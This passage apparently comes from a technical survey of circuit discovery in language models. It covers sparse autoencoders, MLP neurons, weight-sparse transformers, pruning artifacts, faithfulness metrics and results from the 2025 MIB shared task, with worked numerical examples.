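Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1 that represents one feature. The non-negative number fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the features don't reproduce. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model whose vectors have 512 coordinates. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features, or 32,768, and only a few should be active at once.

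In its usual form, training minimises

‖ε(x)‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …),

averaged over many inputs. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every fᵢ and double every vᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

This penalty limits how many features are active on a single input. Unlike a mask, it doesn't select features for a particular behaviour, so finding the features behind verb agreement takes a separate search.

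The L1 term also causes shrinkage, as in the regression example. A feature with a true strength of 5 might always come out at 4.5, and the missing 0.5 becomes part of the error.

Newer autoencoders avoid shrinkage by limiting the number of active features rather than their size. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest features at full strength and sets the others to zero. It needs no λ, but it uses as many features for a simple input as for a complicated one. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead gives each feature a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a strength of 5 stays at 5 and a strength of 0.8 becomes 0. Training adjusts the thresholds under a penalty on the number of active features, with a straight-through estimator for the jump. For Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, Marks and colleagues used JumpReLU autoencoders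 from Gemma Scope, a public collection.

### Choosing features for one behaviour

Marks and colleagues choose features by their estimated effects, without a mask or a second penalty. They take pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimate how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if one feature took its value from the other input. They average this over many pairs and keep every feature whose estimate exceeds a threshold, then use a second threshold to select the edges. Raising either threshold shortens the list it selects, as raising λ does in a penalised search.

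Attribution patching gives these estimates quickly, but it fails where a unit's effect has levelled off. Suppose a behaviour scores min(1, 2a), and the activation a is 1 for the normal input and 0 for the other. The slope at 1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but replacing the activation would lower the score from 1 to 0. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching worked well for most features but underestimated some in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients, which average the slope over ten points between the two activations. In the example, the slope is 2 below a = 0.5 and 0 above it, so the average is about 1, which is the true effect. Integrated gradients still miss duplicate units, because changing one has no effect at any of the ten points while the other stays active.

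The autoencoder's error may contain information that the model uses. Without the error, the model would run on an imperfect copy of its activations, and the circuit would explain that altered model. Marks and colleagues treat the error as another node, which the search can select or leave out. The features and the error always add up to the original activation, so the complete graph reproduces the model exactly.

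An error node is an entire vector with hundreds of coordinates and no known meaning, yet it counts as one node. Marks and colleagues concede that this makes a direct comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested circuits without error nodes. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the results, while leaving out those in the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. With all error nodes available, the approximate sizes for verb agreement were:

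| Model | Nodes that explain most of the behaviour | Neurons that explain half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 50,000 |

Both kinds of circuit were scored only on their later two-thirds, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words.

Human raters also found the features significantly more interpretable than neurons in Pythia-70M, and the features in the circuits more interpretable than random ones. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have", both models have features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Some of these promote the matching verb form directly. Others work with features that detect where the clause begins and ends and help carry this information past it.

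### Neurons inside the MLP block

The "neurons" in that comparison were coordinates of the vectors that attention and MLP blocks output. Arora and colleagues argue that these were the wrong units to examine. An MLP block computes hidden values from its input, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a weight matrix to produce its output. The hidden values are the activations of the MLP neurons, and each output coordinate is a weighted sum of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP block has 14,336 hidden values and 4,096 output coordinates.

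Suppose one neuron detects plural nouns and adds half its activation to each of four output coordinates. Including this signal takes one unit in a circuit of hidden neurons but four in a circuit of output coordinates. Those four coordinates also carry contributions from other neurons. In a real model, a neuron can write to all 4,096 coordinates.

A more general reason to prefer the hidden values is that the individual output coordinates are largely arbitrary. A researcher could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads or writes them, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. But rotating the hidden values would change the model's behavior, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Arora and colleagues suggest that this favors representations that align with individual neurons.

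They tested the idea on the same four kinds of agreement sentence, using 300 pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. They ranked units by integrated gradients, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their averages. Circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar quality, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

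A better ranking method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. During the backward pass, it holds attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values for the current input. This makes most of the model linear, so RelP needs only one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten. An MLP neuron in Llama still multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 2 and 3, the product is 6. The slopes are 3 and 2, so multiplying each number by its slope credits 6 to each, or 12 in total. RelP halves the slopes so that the total is 6. The final tests use the unmodified model.

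This ranking produced the circuit of about 200 neurons with nearly ideal faithfulness and completeness. Hidden values also outperformed outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in tests where the ranking used single sentences instead of matched pairs. Widening the autoencoders had little effect on circuit size.

The figure of 200 also depends on how units are counted. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two word positions as two nodes. Attention heads aren't counted in this comparison and keep running normally. There are also far more connections than neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest edges between them, they still needed about 100,000 edges for more than 80% faithfulness.

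### Are neurons too tangled to use?

Many researchers turned to autoencoders because they believed neurons were too tangled to explain a model's behaviour. Part of that belief is that a behaviour is spread over too many neurons to list. The results on verb agreement are strong evidence against this, at least for simple behaviours in these models, because neurons gave an explanation as sparse as learned features did, without training an autoencoder or leaving an error term.

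The evidence is less favourable to neurons on the other claim, that each one responds to a mixture of unrelated things. In one agreement circuit, the highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations seem to come from plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Its automatic descriptions mention the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts", neither of which suggests its role in English agreement. A neuron can therefore be important to a behaviour and still be hard to label, and ablating it may affect other behaviour.

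Arora and colleagues also tested whether they could find steps of reasoning in a model's neurons. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons for this question, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These tests support the roles of the chosen groups but leave out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret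 easily.

An earlier study of the same question used cross-layer transcoders, which learn sparse features that replace the MLP blocks and can write to every later layer. These can hide intermediate steps, because a feature that is already active can contribute to several layers with little added sparsity penalty. In a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output with first-layer features alone, although the network needs its second layer to combine the two XOR results.

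### Training a model with few connections

All these methods work on a model that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. (The first author, Leo Gao of OpenAI, isn't the Gao who led the study of hallucination neurons.) In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

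Gao and colleagues make the weights sparse by limiting how many can be nonzero, rather than with a penalty. After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The number it keeps falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. A milder limit on activations keeps one in four. They also tried hard concrete gates on the weights, but these gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity. With a strong penalty, the gates often switched off all the weights, and the model stopped learning.

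Sparser weights make a model less capable if its total size stays fixed. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves its predictions and makes its circuits smaller. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

### Pruning with step functions

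To find circuits in these models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. The nodes of a circuit are very fine-grained. Each is an MLP neuron, one channel of an attention head's query, key or value, or one channel where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one non-zero weight between two nodes.

Every node has a score between −1 and 1. A step function keeps the node if its score is positive, and otherwise fixes its activation at the average over the training text. The search minimises

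task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

with a straight-through estimator that uses the slope of a sigmoid. The starting value of c is 0.0001, at which 100 nodes add 0.01 to the loss. An automatic procedure then tunes c and seven other settings, with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

After training, the program searches for the number of nodes that just meets a target loss, normally 0.15. At that loss, the circuit gives the right answer a probability of about 86%. The final number of nodes can differ substantially from the number at the end of training. The program also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

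Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Removing the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance.

The ratio can mislead because an edge is a non-zero weight. If 100 neurons all read from the same 100 channels, they have 10,000 edges in a dense model. If only one weight in 1,000 survives, a random block of this size has about 10 edges. A sparse model can therefore have far fewer edges in its circuits even if just as many nodes take part. Inspecting particular circuits gives better evidence that the computation is simpler.

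### Closing a string in 12 nodes

In one of the 20 tasks, the model has to close a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP block respond to the opening quotation mark. One produces a "quote detector" signal, which is positive for both kinds of mark. The other produces a "quote type" signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

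An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head attends to wherever the detector is active and copies the type from there. The sign of the copied number determines which mark comes next. Suppose the match between query and key is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The quotation mark then receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 94% of the attention. If the type signal is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94.

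The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace this mechanism without knowing the task in advance. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, while others also respond to unrelated things.

A second circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, led to testable predictions. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment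 before a flat list caused the opposite error, also as expected from the circuit.

These are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for hand analysis because their circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work, including removing unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. For the bracket circuit, they also had to rescale some nodes to compensate for removing redundant parts. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so tracing it without a task to guide the search would probably be difficult.

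Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. In the string task, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

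### Circuits that do the task differently

A pruned circuit can be small and readable but still work differently from the model it came from. Zhang (2026) warns in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that circuits found with learned masks can follow rules the model doesn't use, exploit its normalisation layers, or generalise differently. Another researcher had found all three problems in early 2026 by repeating the sparse training and pruning on short English sentences.

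The replication, which counted nodes instead of edges, confirmed part of the original result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of the two-name task. On a third task, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

Another task used an arbitrary rule in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word a probability of more than 95%. The ordinary pronoun task took about 10 nodes, so the arbitrary rule was harder to produce. The model has no reason to have learned this rule, which suggests that the search built the behaviour out of parts that normally do something else.

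In the ordinary pronoun task, the circuit also lacks a step that the full model performs, in which an attention head attends from the last word back to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, because the search removed all its query and key nodes. The circuit still gives the right answers because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. It therefore doesn't explain how the full model finds the name.

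Pruning can also change the meaning of individual nodes. One node responds negatively to female names in the pruned circuit but positively to male names in the full model. Another detects questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't show whether the sentence is a question. Labels based on the pruned circuit would be wrong for both nodes in the full model.

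The clearest test used sentences that the search had not trained on. In the simplified two-name task, a sentence mentions two people, and the final "him" or "her" refers to the first. The training sentences always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 met the target loss on the training sentences, but many of their circuits had found only the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

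Normalisation layers can also make a circuit look better than it is. They rescale activations to a standard size, so they amplify what is left after most nodes are removed. Suppose the full model's activations have a size of 10 and contribute 1 towards the right answer. Dividing that contribution by the size gives 0.1. A pruned circuit with a size of 2 and a contribution of 0.5 ends with 0.25, although it has lost half of the original contribution. Fixing the scaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because it improved generalisation to same-gender sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

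These tests are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. They also used zero as the replacement value, because it usually gave smaller circuits than the averages that Gao and colleagues used. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have had around 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The bracket circuit correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model, a test that many of the two-name circuits failed.

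Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that their circuits don't meet the strictest standard of faithfulness, causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when the nodes outside it take any values from ordinary text. Their search instead fixes each of those nodes at its average. Because it fixes them all at once, it can remove nodes whose errors cancel out. If removing one node shifts the output by 3 and removing another shifts it by −3, removing both looks harmless. Ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside nodes would expose such cancellations.

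### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

Removing weights from a finished model takes much less computation than training a sparse one, so it would be useful if it also made circuits simpler. Zhang tested whether it does on DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. Zhang then trained the model further to recover its accuracy, which came within a few percentage points of the original after 70% of the weights were removed, but stayed about 20 points below it after 90% were removed.

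Zhang used a learned mask and a penalty on the number of nodes to look for a separate circuit for each of 100 classes. Zhang took three precautions. The circuit had to reproduce the model's decisions instead of the correct labels. Each normalisation layer had to divide by at least the scale it has in the full model, which prevents the amplification described above. Finally, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they all agreed equally well with the models they came from.

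| Weights removed | Share of all nodes in circuit | Share of remaining weights in circuit | Agreement with the model | Agreement without the limit on normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 22.8% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 15.8% | 24.2% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 15.8% | 24.9% | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Agreement is measured before trimming with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pruned models' circuits contain about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original model's, but only because pruning removed weights everywhere. These circuits have slightly more nodes than the original's and take up at least as large a share of the remaining weights. Even the smallest average circuit size is 15.0% of 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000 nodes for one class. Without the limit on normalisation, agreement falls most for the original model, which can make the pruned models' circuits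 look smaller by comparison.

The circuits identified weights that matter to their classes. Pruning 70% of the weights without further training lowered accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the original alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring each class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage from Wanda pruning, measured by the log probability of the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

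The results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that a model can organise its computation around sparsity as it learns, while pruning after training only removes weights from a computation already in place. Training the same image model with sparse weights from the start would test this, but Zhang hasn't done so.

### Changing a trained model to shrink a circuit

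Further training can also concentrate one behaviour in an existing model. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) freezes the base model's weights and adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter. It looks for the smallest set of edges that lowers accuracy on the task by at most 0.05 and raises perplexity on other text by at most 5%. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text.

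Each round ranks the remaining edges by their estimated effects and closes the weakest 30%. A closed edge carries the activation it has on a corrupted prompt. The adapter then trains to reproduce the original model's predictions through the edges that are still open, because training on the right answers could teach it a new way to do the task. If the result fails either condition, the program restores the previous state and tries closing a smaller share, down to 5%.

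Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best comparison method on frozen weights in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1. The reduction was about 18-fold for the two-name task and for repeating earlier text, but 5-fold for verb agreement and 3-fold for completing Python documentation. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 cases, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model.

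These counts use the coarse graph of GPT-2 small, which has 2,041 edges and represents each MLP block as a single component. A circuit with 20 of these edges may therefore contain thousands of neurons.

Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. For example, a program can try all 8,192 subsets of a 13-edge circuit. Of 19 circuits small enough for this, 11 contained no smaller set of edges that still did the task. These 11 are subset-minimal, as defined in the earlier table, but a smaller circuit could still exist elsewhere in the model.

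The drawback is that the circuit belongs to an altered model. On the two-name task, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which have known roles in the circuit researchers had worked out by hand. A comparable circuit from the frozen model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no known role. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. In 10 of 11 cases, the condensed circuits also predicted the original model's errors better than frozen circuits with the same number of edges. It is harder to judge how closely they match the original model's full predictions. The introduction gives a median KL divergence of 0.215 from the original model, but according to the methods section, this comparison used the adapted model as its reference.

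## How much of a behaviour a small set leaves out

The penalty weight determines how much of a behaviour the search gives up to make the set smaller. Suppose that 55 units take part in a behaviour, in three groups. Five units together contribute 0.80 of the faithfulness, ten contribute 0.15, and forty contribute 0.05, with equal shares inside each group. If the score of a set is its faithfulness minus λ times the number of units, the results are:

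| Units kept | Faithfulness | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.795 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.935 |
| 55 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.945 |

Five units each contribute 0.16 of the behaviour, ten contribute 0.015 each, and the other 40 contribute 0.00125 each. The best set keeps every unit whose contribution exceeds λ, so it has 5 units at λ = 0.02, 15 at λ = 0.01 and all 55 at λ = 0.001. Any λ between 0.015 and 0.16 gives the same five units. A researcher who raised λ almost tenfold and kept getting the same set might take it for the whole mechanism, although it leaves out a fifth of the behaviour.

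### Units for rare inputs

These contributions are averages over many inputs. A unit can contribute 0.015 by helping slightly on every input, or by being essential on 1.5% of inputs and contributing nothing on the rest. The penalty has the same effect in both cases. Suppose each of the 55 units handles its own share of the inputs alone. The set of 15 then reproduces the model perfectly on 95% of inputs and fails completely on the other 5%. As λ rises, the penalty removes the units for the rarest inputs first, which barely lowers the average.

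A model's mistakes are often rare inputs of this kind. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model. For the two-name task in GPT-2 small, they compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand with circuits from three automatic methods. One of these, EAP-IG, is attribution patching on edges with integrated gradients. With everything outside the circuit at its average, the results were:

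| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The test allows only two answers, so a coin toss would match half of the model's mistakes. All four circuits match fewer than half, so they usually pick the right name when the model picks the wrong one. Their averages stay high because mistakes are rare. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 made 225 mistakes, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model 99% of the time.

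The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits match them less well than right answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the match on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but the match on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also tested Gemma 2 2B on difficult science questions, where mistakes made up 38% of the examples used in the search. A circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Mistakes also tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When the researchers compared mistakes with equally close right answers, the difference shrank or disappeared for some of the science-question circuits but remained on the two-name task.

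They then looked for the missing units by starting from the circuit found by hand and adding attention heads at particular word positions, with a penalty on the number added. Adding 63 of 3,574 candidates raised the share of GPT-2's mistakes that the circuit matched on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its match on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Comparable random additions did less well. Much of what causes GPT-2's mistakes on this task is therefore in heads that the original circuit lacks, and leaving them out hardly affects the circuit's average score.

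### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

The circuit found by hand comes from the study in which Wang and colleagues proposed the faithfulness, completeness and minimality tests. They call the two-name task indirect object identification because the missing word is the person who receives something. Three name mover heads copy the right name to the output, and two negative name movers counteract them by lowering the score of the name they attend to.

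Removing the name movers lowered GPT-2's preference for the right name by only 5%, so Wang and colleagues searched for the heads that had taken over. They added the eight most influential to the circuit as backup name movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, while the others attend to the names in different ways. They suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

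A circuit without the backups can even score better on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit that lacked both the backups and the negative heads. Its average preference differed from the model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, out of a total of 3.56. Any search that combined this measure with a size penalty would therefore choose the smaller circuit. The smaller circuit's gaps appeared when the researchers removed the same heads from it and from the full model. The model often still did the task much better, because it had its backups.

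Backup heads also distort rankings based on effects measured separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the preference for the right name fell when they replaced the activations of the main or the backup name movers. The effect was 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, so a short list based on these effects would start with the backups. When the researchers also held later heads at their normal values so they couldn't compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

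### How the test affects the score

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the circuit's faithfulness depends on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that every such test involves:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons;
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths;
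- which replacement value to use;
- whether to ablate at every word position or only at some;
- whether to destroy the normal signal or to restore it in a corrupted run;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit with some of these choices changed. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Replacing activations with those from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Scores were also lower when the ablation ignored the word positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Using more sentences to compute each average raised the score.

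The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the preference over all prompts, for the circuit and for the model, and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's preference is 5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1. The averages are 2.75 and 2.5, so the score is 91%. If we divide first, the two prompts score 80% and 200%, and the average is 140%. Dividing first also raised the score on the real task. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model barely prefers either name. Scores on ordinary prompts varied a lot too, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

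The circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 are just as sensitive to the replacement value:

| Circuit | Averages | Another sentence | Optimal constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning has the best score with activations from another sentence and the worst with averages. Its masks are trained with activations from another sentence, so the close match there is expected.

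Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher chooses an ablation, because the ablation partly determines the task. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over sentences of the same structure keeps the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to decide which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well.

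Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a Tracr model, whose correct circuit is supposed to be known. The model computes what share of the letters so far are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing this edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model. Earlier researchers had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but the search methods they tested replaced activations with ones from other inputs and so missed it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tested recovered it perfectly. A penalised search will likewise leave out any unit whose contribution the replacement value already provides.

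### Scoring the whole curve

A single circuit gives only one point on the curve of faithfulness against size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, scores the whole curve. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, explain how it works. Each method supplies circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, or a ranking of edges from which the program can build them. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from a counterfactual input. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two measures are

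CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is ideal.

In the three-group example, adding the strongest units first takes the curve to 0.80 at 9% of the units and 0.95 at 27%. CPR is about 0.90 and CMD about 0.10. The two add up to 1 if the curve never rises above 1, but they can rank methods differently when circuits score above 1. A method whose circuits always score 1.5 has a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. One whose circuits always score 0.8 has a CPR of 0.8 and a CMD of 0.2, so it is worse by CPR but better by CMD. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding the parts that help a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

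Both measures depend mostly on large circuits. Sizes above 10% of the edges make up 90% of the range, and sizes below 1% make up 1% of it. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 edges. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the model's behaviour up to that size and all of it beyond, its CMD would be about 0.01, which is among the best scores on the benchmark. A low CMD is therefore not evidence that a circuit small enough to read can do the task.

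Edges that work against the right answer cause another problem. For CMD, the benchmark ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, so edges with large negative scores enter the circuit early. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that correctly identifying these edges can therefore worsen a method's CMD.

### An exact solver in the 2025 shared task

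EAP-IG led on most of the benchmark's original tests. In 2025 a shared task invited researchers to do better, and three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. On hidden test data for the two-name task, the scores included:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
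| Edge Pruning, started from EAP-IG scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.37 | 1.71 |
| Average of four rankings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Integer linear program | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Random rankings had a CMD of 0.75 in GPT-2 and 0.72 in Qwen. The average of four rankings had the highest CPR. It combined three kinds of attribution patching with the Edge Pruning masks in the row above it. Those masks did nearly as well alone, so penalised masks were competitive with the best methods. But a CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits' preference for the right name was 2.43 times as strong as the model's. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. Neither the masks nor the average had scores for the benchmark's two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

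The integer linear program came from Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. The benchmark usually builds a circuit greedily, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. For example, if there is room for two edges, the edges from components A and B to the output might score 5 and 2, while the edges from the input to A and B score 3 and 9. The greedy method first takes A's edge to the output, then the edge from the input to A, for a total of 8. It can't add the edge that scores 9 because B isn't in the circuit, so it misses the path through B, which totals 11.

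An integer linear program considers all the edges together. If edge e has the score a_e, and x_e is 1 when the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise, the program maximises

Σ a_e x_e, with Σ x_e ≤ k.

Every component in the circuit except the input and output must also have an incoming and an outgoing edge. The limit k works as it does in a k-sparse probe, so there is no λ to choose.

Nikankin and colleagues combined the program with two other changes. One reserves a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. The other, bootstrapping, recalculates the scores on ten random resamples of the data and drops edges whose scores aren't reliably positive or negative. In GPT-2 on the two-name task, the scores of 9.1% of edges changed sign between samples.

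The exact solver mattered less than the bootstrap filter. On validation data, using the solver alone instead of the greedy method lowered CPR in four of six settings and improved CMD in three. Adding the filter to the greedy method raised CPR in all six. The solver found circuits with much higher total scores, but these were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't match the edges' true importance. Interactions between edges are one likely reason, since a sum of separate scores can't represent two edges that replace each other.

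### Standings in 2026

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) improves the scores themselves by correcting for how the slope changes between the normal and the replacement activation. The corrected scores did better than attribution patching and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings, the exception being the two-name task in Gemma 2 2B. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of attribution patching and EAP-IG.

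JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is more like a learned mask. It trains a score for every component and uses the scores to draw random sets of a given size. It raises the scores of components in sets whose replacement changes the output most, and it shrinks the sets during training. In each draw, it can also hold some later components at their normal values to keep backup components from compensating for the replaced ones.

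Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that, on the benchmark's public test data, a single untuned run of their method beat the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method, on CMD. It also won on two new measures based on removing the circuit, one of which subtracts the damage to other tasks. They do not list a win on CPR, which they criticise for rewarding overshoot. The CMD result is more independent evidence than the removal results, because they designed the removal measures along with the method.

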